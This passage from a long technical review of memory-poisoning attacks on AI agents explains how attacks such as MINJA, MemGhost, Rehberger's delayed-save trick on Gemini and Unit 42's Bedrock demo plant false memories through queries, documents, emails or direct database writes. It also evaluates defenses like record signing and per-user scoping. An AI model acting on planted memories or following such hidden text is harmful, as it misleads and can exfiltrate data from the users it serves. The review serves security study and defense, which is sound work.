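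None of these incidents involves an insider, but an employee who administers the database would fit the *AgentPoison* threat model better than most outsiders, because they can insert records, read existing ones and find out which embedding model the company uses. For a company's own agent, the number of people with write access is more useful than any internet scan.

### Could the attacker already do worse?

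Some developers don't treat an attack on memory files as a security flaw. OpenClaw's security policy states that anyone who can edit these files has "already crossed the trusted operator boundary", and lists reports that require such access as out of scope. Anthropic gave Cisco a similar answer, saying that it fully trusts the user of the machine, intentionally lets scripts running as that user change memories, and expects users to vet the packages they install.

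This objection rests on three premises:

1. Writing to the memory store takes the same access as running code on the agent's computer.
2. An attacker with that access can already do at least as much harm in other ways.
3. Changing the memory doesn't make the harm last longer or harder to detect.

If an agent keeps its memory in text files on a laptop, writing to that memory usually takes the same access as running code on the laptop, as it did in Cisco's test. But if the memory is in a separate database, an attacker can change what the agent reads without being able to run anything on the agent's computer. For example, a visitor to an open Chroma server could do this to a chatbot, as could someone with a leaked database key.

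The harm an attacker could do without poisoning memory also varies. TrapDoor's script had already stolen passwords and keys, so poisoning an instruction file added little to what the attacker could immediately do. Poisoning may add more for an attacker who can only edit a database, because the agent may be able to send email or approve expenses, and changing a record may be the attacker's only way to influence those actions. Even so, access to a database can allow harm without changing any records. Orca's researchers found working passwords in one open database and used them to log in to customer accounts on another service.

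For agents on personal computers, the reply is strongest on duration and detection. VirusTotal argues that text in an agent's startup files outlasts the removal of the skill that put it there. It also works without a suspicious background program or contact with the attacker's server, both of which security tools look for. A package that runs for a few seconds could therefore influence an agent for months. VirusTotal bases this argument on how the method works and doesn't measure how often security tools miss it. Anyone who thinks to open the file can also read the text.

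But attackers with full access have other ways to keep it. TrapDoor used scheduled tasks and remote-login tools as well as instruction files. Cisco's code changed the user's command-line settings so that memory would switch back on if the user had disabled it. In both cases the memory or instruction file was one foothold among several, and removing the attacker would have required cleaning all of them.

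For a single-user agent with local files, such as OpenClaw or Claude Code, the objection is correct that the attacker gained access through some earlier failure, so a published attack that starts by editing the file doesn't demonstrate a new way in. Developers can reasonably say that preventing the earlier failure is someone else's job, but the planted text can still do harm, and anyone cleaning up after an infection should check the memory and instruction files. For a company chatbot with a separate database, the objection fails whenever someone can write to the database but can't control the agent. The risk is greatest when that agent has powerful tools or many people rely on its answers.

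### What signing records can and cannot stop

Sharma's defense is designed for that separate database. SMSR, short for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, distinguishes an attacker who writes straight to the database from a legitimate user who adds false records through the agent. A trusted server holds a secret key $K$ and attaches a signature to each record that arrives through the approved path:

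$$\tau_i = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{content}_i \,\|\, \text{session}_i \,\|\, \text{time}_i)$$

HMAC is a standard method for computing a short code from a message and a secret key. The bars mean that the server joins the three pieces of information. When the agent searches its memory, the system discards any record whose code doesn't match. An attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have the key can't produce a valid code, however convincing the false record looks.

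Sharma tested this on an agent that answers questions about an invented company's policies, such as how much an employee may spend without approval. In each of 15 scenarios, a language model judged whether the agent gave the attacker's false answer. The memory store held 10 or 20 legitimate records.

| How the false record got in | No defense | Signatures only | Signatures and repeated sampling |
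|---|---|---|---|
| Written straight to the database, one or three records | 93–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Signed, one record added to 10 | 93.3% | 100% | 37.8% |
| Signed, three records added to 10 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| Signed, one record added to 20 | Not reported | Not reported | 8.0% |
| Saved by the agent itself after an attacker's queries, store of 20 | 65.3% | Not reported | 5.3% |

As expected from their design, signatures stopped every direct write but did nothing against signed records. A filter for suspicious words and unusual text let 87% to 100% of the direct-write attacks succeed.

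The repeated sampling in the last column is meant for legitimate users who turn hostile. The system finds the 20 signed records closest to the query, draws five at random and has the agent answer from those. It does this five times and returns an answer of the kind that the judge found most often. If one of the 20 records is false, each draw includes it with probability 5/20, or 25%. The false answer needs at least three of the five draws to win a majority. Assuming the agent always believes a false record it sees, the chance of this is

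$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}(0.25)^i(0.75)^{5-i} \approx 10.4\%$$

The measured 8.0% is just below this limit. The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds records, and with two false records among the 20, the limit rises to 40.2%. Sharma suggests capping how much each user can write and checking for near-duplicates to keep the number of false records low. The method also takes ten model calls per question instead of one, and the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%.

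Sharma describes the 8.0% as a reduction from 93–100%, but those baseline rates come from the smaller store. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison, because both its figures come from the store of 20. The attack in that row is also more realistic, since the attacker only talked to the agent, which then wrote and signed the false record itself.

Sharma calls the direct database writes "MINJA-style" and reports that signatures cut them to 0%. The label could mislead readers, because MINJA is Dong and colleagues' query-only attack, in which the agent writes the record. That record would carry a valid signature, and Sharma's last experiment treats it as validly signed.

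Signing has gaps even against someone who breaks into the database. Sharma assumes that this attacker can add records but can't change or delete them, whereas UpGuard's demonstration includes deletion. Checking signatures doesn't show that a genuine record is missing. An attacker could also copy a record before the company deletes it and put it back later, and it would still pass the check. Sharma warns that the defense fails if the key is stolen or if there is any way to write to memory without going through the signing server.

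When an agent runs on a personal computer, the signing key is hard to protect. Malware running as the user could read a key stored in the user's files, or use the signing program to sign a false record. Signing would help there only if the key were on a separate system that could distinguish the agent's requests from those of other programs.

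## Deciding whether one user's queries can affect another user's memory

An attacker who can't reach the database may still have an ordinary account with the agent. Dong and colleagues designed MINJA (Memory INJection Attack) for this attacker, who only sends queries, which lead the agent to write the bad record itself. The record reaches a second user because the agent keeps one memory store for everyone. If a product gives each user a separate store, MINJA can't spread a record from one user to another.

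### How an ordinary user plants the record

MINJA exploits agents that use past runs as worked examples. Suppose the attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the first patient and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up the second patient instead. The agent repeats the explanation as the first step of its reasoning, and the software saves the run.

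At this point the stored question is longer and odder than what the victim will type, so a similarity search might not retrieve it. The attacker repeats the process, cutting the explanation a little each time. The agent retrieves its own earlier runs as examples and keeps making the substitution with less prompting each time. Eventually the store holds a normal-looking question paired with corrupted reasoning, which the agent imitates when the victim asks something similar.

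Dong and colleagues tested six combinations of agent, data and language model, with nine pairs of victim and target terms in each.

| Agent and data | Model | What the attacker changes | Injection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | The patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, eICU | GPT-4 | The medication | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | The product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
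| Online shopping | GPT-4o | The product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | The answer | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | The answer | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success. An attack counts as successful when a test query contains the victim's term and the agent's response includes the attacker's reasoning, whether or not the agent completes the task. On the multiple-choice agent, attack success ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the pair of terms, with only ten test queries for each pair.

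The attack queries contain the victim's term, so the attack works only if the medical agent answers the attacker's questions about the victim. That is plausible for a tool that hospital staff use to query any patient's record. In a service where patients look up their own records, an agent that answered such questions would already be leaking the victim's data.

The attacker also has to type the attack into a live system under some account, where the operator can look for it. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen the queries. With instructions written specifically for the medical agent, it caught 261 of the 270 attack queries aimed at that agent, but none of the 225 aimed at the other two. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 244 of the medical agent's attack queries and 82 of the others, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on one of the medical data sets.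 An operator therefore has a good chance of noticing this attack if they know what to look for, but may otherwise miss most of the queries.

### ChatGPT as evidence of shared memory

Dong and colleagues defend their assumption that all users share one memory store by calling the design common and citing several agent frameworks. They also cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, which they describe as "enabling all users to share their saved memories".

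The setting determines whether OpenAI may use a person's content to improve its models, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and it is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Memory, which personalises the user's own responses, has separate controls. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that when the training setting is on, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats. The misreading may go back to OpenAI's announcement of the memory feature, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which says the company may use memories "to improve our models for everyone".

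When an agent retrieves a memory, the stored text enters its context and the agent can imitate it the same day, but if a company trains on that memory, the text becomes a tiny part of the data that shapes a later model. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it also takes steps to reduce the personal information in that data. Someone might still try to poison a model through its training data, but that would be a different attack, and MINJA's success rates don't measure how well it would work.

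Dong and colleagues also name ChatGPT as a product where user feedback helps decide which runs the agent stores. Here too, OpenAI's help pages describe how feedback is used in training. If a user gives a response a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.

ChatGPT's training setting is therefore not evidence for the assumption that users share memory. The assumption does hold for the research agents in the experiments and for some newer products.

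### Account hijacking as a substitute

When each user has a separate memory, Dong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get around this isolation by posing as the victim, for example by hijacking the victim's account. They argue that this is far more feasible than gaining a designer's or system administrator's privileges. Torres and colleagues object that the attacker would then need the victim's credentials, and their own threat model assumes that user accounts are secure.

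Stealing a password is probably easier than breaking into a provider's database, but an attacker with the victim's password has much more access than a query-only attacker. In ChatGPT, they could read the victim's past chats and perhaps draw on connected services such as Gmail. They also wouldn't need MINJA's gradual shortening, because ChatGPT saves details when its user explicitly asks it to. None of the MINJA experiments involves a hijacked account, so the 76.8% figure doesn't apply to this attack. Dong and colleagues recommend that developers use memory isolation and strong user authentication, which would make little sense if hijacking made isolation useless.

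Account hijacking therefore doesn't make MINJA a realistic attack on a personal assistant. But changing the password after a break-in doesn't delete a planted memory, so anyone who recovers a stolen account should also review the assistant's stored memories.

Stolen credentials matter more when users share an agent's memory. Wang and colleagues note that in a shared workplace assistant, messages from any compromised member account can influence the agent's responses to everyone else. The attacker then needs only the least protected account in the group, however strong the victim's own password is.

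### Which deployed agents share memory

The table covers products from three companies. Claude Tag is Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, and its entries are based on Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* and *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*. Copilot Memory is the memory feature of GitHub's coding assistant, and GitHub documents who can use it. The OpenAI entries are based on the company's general page on memory, *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, *Projects in ChatGPT* and *Workspace agents security overview* (2026).

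| Memory | Who can add to it | Whose sessions can draw on it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal or Business account | The account's user | The same user |
| ChatGPT, shared project | Any member of the project | All members, inside the project |
| OpenAI workspace agent, used in ChatGPT | Each user separately | The same user |
| OpenAI workspace agent, used in Slack | People using it in that channel | The same channel |
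| Claude Tag, public channel | Anyone in the channel | The whole workspace, including private channels |
| Claude Tag, private channel | Anyone in the channel | The same channel |
| Copilot Memory, repository facts | Users with write access to the repository | Everyone with Copilot Memory for that repository |
| Copilot Memory, personal preferences | The user | The same user |

#### Consumer assistants

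One ChatGPT user's queries normally can't affect another user's memory. Even colleagues on the same Business plan can't transfer memories to each other.

Shared projects are an exception. In a shared project, ChatGPT can draw on every member's project chats and files, but not on anyone's personal memories from outside the project. If the owner of a personal project selects "Anyone with a link", any logged-in user with the link can join, up to 5 to 100 collaborators depending on the owner's plan. A stranger with the link could start a chat containing a false claim, and ChatGPT might use that claim when answering another member. Members with edit access can also change the project's instructions and files, which is a more direct way to influence the answers.

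OpenAI provides no list of what a project remembers, so a member who suspects a false memory would have to find the chat it came from. The documentation shows that one member's chats can affect what ChatGPT remembers for another, but not how often this would happen.

#### Team agents in chat channels

OpenAI's workspace agents, which companies build for repeated tasks, keep a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT but a shared memory for each channel in Slack. A reviewer who tested such an agent only in ChatGPT would wrongly conclude that users can't affect each other. By default, a person must approve any action that changes something in another system, which limits what a planted record could do unnoticed.

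Claude Tag shares memory more widely. By default, anyone in the connected Slack workspace can use it, even without a Claude account, and anyone in a channel can save or change its memories, though administrators can restrict use to people with the right account or role. Claude Tag is off by default in channels that include guests, and it never works in channels shared with another company. The likely attacker is therefore an employee, or someone using an employee's account.

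Anthropic's rules for private channels protect secrets better than they prevent the spread of false information. What Claude learns in a private channel stays there, but sessions in that channel also read the memory of the whole workspace. Someone outside the private channel could therefore affect answers inside it by saving a false statement in a public channel.

In *Inside Claude Tag*, Pluto Security tested some of these boundaries in its own workspace. One user saved a harmless made-up fact in a public channel. A second user, who had never belonged to that channel, asked about it in another public channel and received it word for word. Later, Claude brought up the fact in reply to an open-ended question that hadn't mentioned it. A fact saved in a private channel did not appear in a public one.

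These tests show that one user's record can reach another user, but they give no success rates and don't show the record causing a harmful action. Claude's first reply also linked to the original Slack message, so the second user could see where the claim came from. In separate tests, Claude refused every hidden instruction that Pluto Security tried. Those refusals may not carry over to a false statement, such as one about which server to use, because it contains no instruction to refuse.

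An attacker wouldn't need MINJA's method in Claude Tag, since any channel member can ask Claude to remember something. MINJA's success rates don't apply either, because MINJA depends on the agent imitating whole past runs, and Claude Tag stores short notes. According to Anthropic's *Access bundle*, the earlier Claude app for Slack has no memory, and a company can still choose that version for particular channels.

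#### Repository memory in coding tools

Copilot Memory saves personal preferences, which affect only the user they came from, and facts about a repository (the shared store of a project's code). It creates repository facts only in response to actions by people with write access, so a stranger can't plant one just by asking Copilot questions. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026), a permission prompt in the command-line version shows the user whether a new entry will be private or visible to all contributors.

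Copilot also stores each repository fact with references to the code that supports it, and checks those references against the current branch before using the fact. A false claim with no support in the code should fail this check. Copilot deletes facts that go unused for 28 days, and repository owners can review and delete them earlier.

The attacker in this case is a malicious contributor with write access, or someone who has taken over such a contributor's account. Either can already change the code, so poisoning the memory may add little harm. It adds more when a team requires a second person to approve code changes, because GitHub's documentation describes no such approval for a repository fact. A fact that one Copilot feature stores can also influence another, including the feature that reviews colleagues' code.

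#### Clinical and customer-service agents

Wang and colleagues give Nuance DAX Copilot and Epic AI Charting as examples of shared memory in medicine. They describe both as agents that summarise conversations between patients and clinicians into records that several care providers later read. Their product links go to the companies' general websites, and they cite two other works for the description.

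Even if the description is right, a shared patient record differs from the memory that MINJA attacks. An error in one patient's notes could mislead that patient's next doctor, but MINJA requires the agent to retrieve a record one user created and use it as an example when answering another user. Wang and colleagues don't say that either system does this. ChatGPT for Healthcare has an improved memory feature that draws on past chats, but OpenAI turns it off by default and tells users not to enter protected health information when using it.

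With a customer-service agent, the answer depends on whether new conversations enter the store automatically. UpGuard found a chatbot database of old support conversations that any customer's question could retrieve. But the business had loaded those conversations itself, and a customer could plant a new one only if the business kept adding them without review.

### What separate memories cost

Giving each user a separate memory stops MINJA, but it also prevents users from benefiting from each other's work. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep that benefit in *SAFE-Mem* by recording which users each memory has authority over. A user's statement has authority only over that user. Another person's agent can still retrieve it, but only as a report of what someone said.

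The system checks again when the agent is about to use a tool. If the agent tries to look up a patient number that the user didn't mention, and that number appears only in other users' memories, the system blocks the call. Li and colleagues use the term "scope" for the limit on which users a memory can apply to.

The test ran the published MINJA attack on EHRAgent, the medical-records agent from the MINJA experiments, using GPT-4o-mini and a public demonstration set of patient records. "Drafted" is the rate at which the agent responded to the victim's questions by writing code for the wrong patient, and "executed" is the rate at which it ran such code. "Memories lost" is the share of memories retrieved for harmless questions that the defense removed.

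| Defense | Drafted | Executed | Memories lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 69.0% | 0% |
| A-MemGuard | 26.7% | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| Separate memory for each user | 0% | 0% | 71.4% |
| SAFE-Mem | 72.4% | 0% | 2.0% |
| SAFE-Mem without the scope check | 42.9% | 44.4% | 2.0% |

A-MemGuard, which checks the retrieved memories for agreement, weakened the attack but removed many useful memories. With SAFE-Mem, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but the system refused to run it. This protects the victim from acting on someone else's record, but the victim doesn't get the right record either, so an attacker could still disrupt the service.

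The experiment is small. Its percentages match fractions of about 30 questions, so the rise in drafted code from 66.7% (consistent with 20 of 30) to 72.4% (21 of 29) means little. The 44.4% also imperfectly measures what the scope check prevents, because the agent drafted less wrong-patient code in that run to begin with. The drop to zero executions is more convincing because it follows from a fixed rule rather than the model's judgment.

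The 71.4% loss under separate memories depends on the number of users. If $n$ users contribute equally and the search ignores who wrote each record, separating them removes an expected share of

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

of the records that a question would otherwise retrieve. That is 75% for four users and 99% for a hundred. The measure also ignores whatever the agent retrieves from the user's own memory instead, and it doesn't tell us how much worse the answers become. For a personal assistant, the loss may hardly matter, because other people's preferences are of little use to it.

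SAFE-Mem's rule would be harder to apply to a team agent. People use Claude Tag's shared memory partly so that one member can give an instruction for the whole channel, such as how to format reports. Under SAFE-Mem, that instruction would apply only to the person who gave it, unless the company also recorded who may speak for the team. Li and colleagues also assume that the system can identify which user is speaking, so an attacker who hijacked an account would have its owner's full authority.

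### A test for one product

Documentation can be out of date, and administrators can change the defaults. Two accounts, A and B, are enough to check a particular installation.

1. From account A, get the agent to store a harmless and distinctive made-up fact, using only what an ordinary user can do. If the agent learns from finished tasks, include the fact in a task.
2. Open a new session as A and ask a question that requires the fact. If it doesn't come back, change the wording and try again, because a failure at this stage would make the rest of the test meaningless.
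3. Ask the same question from account B, in every place where B can use the agent, such as another channel, a private channel, a direct message or a shared project. Ask a broader question as well, without mentioning the fact.
4. If B receives the fact, list everyone who could have been in A's position. Depending on the product, that may be anyone who can sign up, anyone with a link, every employee or only people with write access.

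If the fact comes back to A reliably and never reaches B, the published query-only results don't apply to that installation. An attacker would need B's credentials or a way to get outside content into B's memory. A new version or a changed sharing setting is a reason to repeat the test.

If the fact reaches B, the next step is to check what the agent does with it. MINJA's 76.8% is a relevant starting point only for an agent that saves whole runs and imitates them. To test an agent that stores notes, A can save a false but harmless rule, such as an unusual file name for reports, and B can then ask for a report. If the agent follows A's rule without telling B where it came from, everyone on the list from step 4 can influence B's work. How serious that is depends on which tools the agent can use for B without asking for approval.

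## Deciding whether outside content can be saved to memory

An attacker with no account and no access to the database can still send an email or publish a web page for the agent to read. Companies have tried something close to this on ordinary users. The more harmful examples come from researchers who tested agents they controlled.

### Attempts on ordinary users

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prewritten prompt. Microsoft (2026) found in February that some companies were also using these prompts to try to make the assistant remember them as a trusted source. The researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and free software made the buttons easy to add.

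These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory or how many recommendations changed as a result. Its example of a successfully planted memory is an illustration with a fictional website. Microsoft also notes that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot. The warning that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised" could be true, but it goes beyond this evidence.

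The route also differs from the one in most research papers. A link of this kind puts the company's text into the user's own message, so the assistant is unlikely to treat it as outside content, and protections that mark documents or emails as untrusted wouldn't help. However, the user has to click the link, and can see the prompt by hovering over it. The case shows that outsiders want to write to other people's assistants and will try it at scale, but it doesn't show that a stranger's email can do so without the user's help.

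### Demonstrations on Gemini and Amazon Bedrock

Dash and colleagues list the Microsoft findings with two other "real-world incidents", involving Gemini and Amazon Bedrock. Those two were demonstrations by security researchers and had no real victims.

Johann Rehberger attacked his own Gemini account and published the method in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* in 2025. Gemini generally avoided using its memory tool while processing untrusted content, so Rehberger delayed the save. He uploaded a document containing hidden text and asked for a summary. The hidden text led Gemini to wait for his next ordinary reply and treat it as a request to save false details about him. Gemini later repeated those details when he asked about himself.

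Google rated the risk as low in likelihood and impact. That seems fair for the case Rehberger showed, because the victim has to upload a stranger's document, keep talking in the same conversation and miss the notice Gemini displays when it saves a memory. The delay has proved useful elsewhere, though. SafeBreach (2026) describes using it in earlier research, after Google's protections had stopped injected text from immediately activating another of Gemini's agents.

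*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a travel assistant that the team built. The assistant ran on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents, and kept a separate memory for each user. The demonstration needed no second reply. At the end of every session, a language model summarised the conversation, including the text of any web page the agent had fetched, and the system stored the summary. In later sessions, the summary became part of the agent's standing instructions.

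The team played a user who had been persuaded to give the assistant a malicious web address. The assistant's reply looked normal because the hidden text on the page targeted the summarising step, not the conversation. Several days later the user booked a trip, and the assistant made the booking and also sent its details to the attacker's server. This is more serious than a false nickname or a biased recommendation, since the assistant had a tool that could send data out.

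Unit 42 used Bedrock's default prompts and did not turn on Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filter against such attacks. Amazon replied that turning on the filter's prompt-attack policy protects against the problem, and Unit 42 agreed that it would stop this attack. The demonstration is therefore a warning for developers who run an agent with minimal protection. Unit 42 reported no success rate, with or without the filter.

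### How often assistants save from a document

Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often such attacks work using 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document and a false memory for the assistant to save. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's manner in conversation (behaviour goals). In the other 200, it was about what an agent should do with its tools (action goals). The user attaches the document and asks something harmless, and the attack succeeds if the assistant saves a memory with the intended meaning.

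The researchers tested two designs. In one, the language model selects when to use a memory tool, as in ChatGPT. In the other, a separate memory manager modelled on Mem0 processes the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep. The manager receives the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document. The false memory can therefore reach the manager only if the assistant repeats the content in its answer, where the user could also read it.

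| Model | Behaviour goals, model saves | Behaviour goals, manager saves | Action goals, model saves | Action goals, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

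These injection rates are for an attack that the researchers found by automated search. They also tried a simpler attack from earlier work. With the memory tool, the simpler attack succeeded in less than 5% of tests on the two GPT models and never on Claude, but in 37% to 79% on the other three models. An operator who tried only this older attack on GPT-5.5 would have wrongly concluded that the assistant was safe.

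The researchers then tested whether the false memory affected a new session without the document. Half of the new requests were related to the memory. For related requests, between 41% and 74% of attempts on behaviour goals succeeded from start to finish, depending on the model. For action goals, the rate was 60% to 66% on four models but 3% on Claude. DeepSeek wasn't part of this calculation. For unrelated requests, the success rate never exceeded 1% for behaviour goals or 5% for action goals. These figures assume that a separate model chooses which memories to bring into the session.

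The paper's abstract gives a different range, 60% to 89%, which is the share of related agent tasks in which the model acted on the false memory once it was in context. (The introduction mistakenly calls this range a retrieval rate.) Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate, acted on the false memory in 60% of these tasks. Its start-to-finish rate for action goals was low because it rarely saved false memories.

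### The software around the model

The injection rates depend on both the model and the set-up it runs in. Pulipaka and colleagues tested three models in set-ups that imitate ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each with its own system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting documents. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 97% of 100 tests in the ChatGPT-like set-up, 3% in the Claude-like one and 1% in the Gemini-like one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 36% in the Claude-like set-up to 77% in the ChatGPT-like one.

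Unlike the ChatGPT-like prompt, the Claude-like prompt includes a warning that stored memories may be malicious. This may explain part of the gap, but the researchers changed everything at once, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The attack may also have suited the ChatGPT-like set-up better. Even in that set-up, Claude saved only 56% of the action goals, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of the resistance came from the model itself.

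A company that runs GPT-5.5 with its own prompt and memory tool could see a rate near either end of this range, so looking up the model's name in the table isn't enough to judge a particular agent.

### What the test on live products adds

The set-ups are reconstructions, so Pulipaka and colleagues checked them against the real products with a manual test on public websites, using 25 documents per product. The test covered ChatGPT, Claude, Kimi and Gemini, though Gemini does not appear in the paper's main discussion. The last column gives the laboratory rate for all 200 action goals.

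| Product and model | Behaviour goals saved | Action goals saved | Action goals in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 12 | 97.0% |
| Gemini, 3.1 Pro | 10 of 13 | 6 of 12 | 67.0% |
| Claude, Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 19 | 6 of 6 | 6.5% |
| Kimi, K2.6 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 12 | 81.0% |

The test used only documents that had already succeeded against each model in the laboratory, and few had succeeded against Claude, so the attacker's perfect score on action goals is weak evidence that Claude is as vulnerable as ChatGPT. The researchers mention 15 successes among Claude's 200 action goals, which matches their count of goals where at least one of several versions of the attack succeeded. The main attack alone succeeded on 13. Having so few successes is probably why they tested six such documents on Claude and 12 on each of the other models.

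Suppose a share $p$ of documents succeed in the laboratory. Let $t$ be the share of those that also succeed on the live product, and $f$ the share of laboratory failures that would succeed there. The rate for a new document on the live product is then

$$P = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

The test estimates $t$ but not $f$. For Claude's action goals, $p$ is 0.065 and the measured $t$ is 1, so $P$ could be as low as 6.5% if every document that failed in the laboratory also fails on the website, or much higher if the reconstruction was stricter than the product. For Gemini, where $t$ was one half, the same calculation gives a minimum of 33.5%. Testing some of the failed documents on the websites would have narrowed these ranges.

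The samples are also small. Even if only 61% of Claude's laboratory successes carried over to the website, all six in a sample of six would still do so about one time in 20.

The test does establish that deployed versions of all four assistants could save a false memory from an uploaded document. It also supports the reconstructions of ChatGPT and Claude, at least for attacks that work. The reconstruction of Gemini is less convincing. In several live runs Gemini replied that it couldn't form memories although the feature was on, and in others it reported saving something that never appeared in the list. The researchers had also given their reconstruction of Gemini a memory tool of their own, because the available descriptions of the product didn't include one. They counted the memories saved in the live test but didn't check whether the products acted on them.

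### Agents that read email on their own

In all of these tests, a user gave the document to the assistant. An email agent that watches the inbox reads incoming messages without the user handing them over, and Torres and colleagues designed their attack, GhostWriter, for such agents. They wrote 16 scenarios, such as a false notice that a colleague's address has changed, and ran each five times on five memory systems with four language models. They tested whether the planted content had any effect by using a later user request chosen to match it.

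The injection rate of about 98% comes from agents that try to save something from every message. Retrieval averaged about 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but fell as low as 57% for some combinations with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B.

The agent then did what the attacker wanted in about 60% of cases on average. Torres and colleagues describe this as activation "after retrieval", which suggests the figure leaves out tests in which the agent never retrieved the content. If so, the success rate from start to finish is below 60%. The rates were lowest (28% to 63%) for ExpeL, which stores past tasks as examples, perhaps because a model treats an example as less binding than a fact.

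The researchers also let a language model decide what was safe to save. Under their strictest policy, which scores each candidate memory on seven points including its source, about 15% of the false memories got through with three of the four models, and 77% with Llama, the smallest. The attacker didn't know about the policy, but the drop from 98% still shows how much the result depends on assuming that the agent saves everything.

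In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested existing agents with a real mail server. Each inbox held ordinary emails and one from the attacker. The attacker gets one attempt, receives no feedback, and doesn't know which language model the agent uses, what is in its memory or what rules the user has set. To compensate, the researchers built a substitute agent and used it to train a model that writes attack emails, an approach they call MemGhost. The attacker can therefore test emails on the substitute as often as necessary before sending one, much like the attacker in *Trojan Hippo*.

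A MemGhost attack counts as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, doesn't reveal this in its reply, and acts on the memory in a new session. In 56 cases not used in training, MemGhost succeeded 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That last figure seems inconsistent with the 6.5% that Pulipaka and colleagues found for the same model. The difference is partly due to the type of false memory, since MemGhost plants facts and preferences, which are closer to the behaviour goals on which Claude saved 64.2%. The surrounding software also differed, and MemGhost writes a new email for each target instead of reusing one template. We therefore can't assume that an email agent built on the same model would be as resistant as Claude was in the chat-like set-up.

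### OpenClaw and Hermes under the same attacks

MPBench, a collection of 3,240 test cases by Dash and colleagues, allows a comparison of two agents that used the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, each with its default settings. The cases cover six kinds of malicious content in contexts such as email, web browsing and file handling.

In the table, "saved" is the injection rate, which the paper calls attack success. "Used" is the share of saved memories that influenced the agent's response to a related request in a later session. The paper calls this retrieval success, although retrieval alone doesn't count.

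| Malicious content | OpenClaw, saved | OpenClaw, used | Hermes, saved | Hermes, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit instruction to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| An instruction tied to the user's next reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until the agent condenses its history | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact with no instruction | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
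| A false record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The paper's overall figures, 50.46% attack success and 41.05% retrieval success, are averages of the two agents and describe neither well. With every kind of content weighted equally, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes both entered memory and had an effect. These shares come from multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results.

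Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes saving more freely and automatically loading memory into every session. The gap is widest for false facts without an instruction, which OpenClaw saved in 8.3% of cases and Hermes in 64.5%. Rehberger's delayed method, in the second row, was the most reliable way to get something into OpenClaw's memory.

Attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 5% of the time in MPBench and 87.5% of the time in MemGhost. MPBench used a different language model and didn't train its attacks against a copy of the agent. In its email, Slack and web cases, it also labelled the malicious text as untrusted and told the agent to treat it that way. A real email may arrive with no such label. The MPBench figure is therefore closer to what a careless attacker could expect, and the MemGhost figure is closer to what a well-prepared one could achieve.

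Coding agents may be harder to poison through outside content. Researchers who tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with four models had difficulty using outside content to get either agent to overwrite its own memory files. But text already planted in those files could still influence current and later sessions.

### What the attacker still needs

Every attack in this section requires that the outside content reaches the agent, that the agent is allowed to save information from it, and that nobody stops the save. The table shows how five products handle this, according to their makers or the researchers who tested them. An update or a setting can change how each product behaves.

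| Product | How the content arrives | Limits on saving from it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
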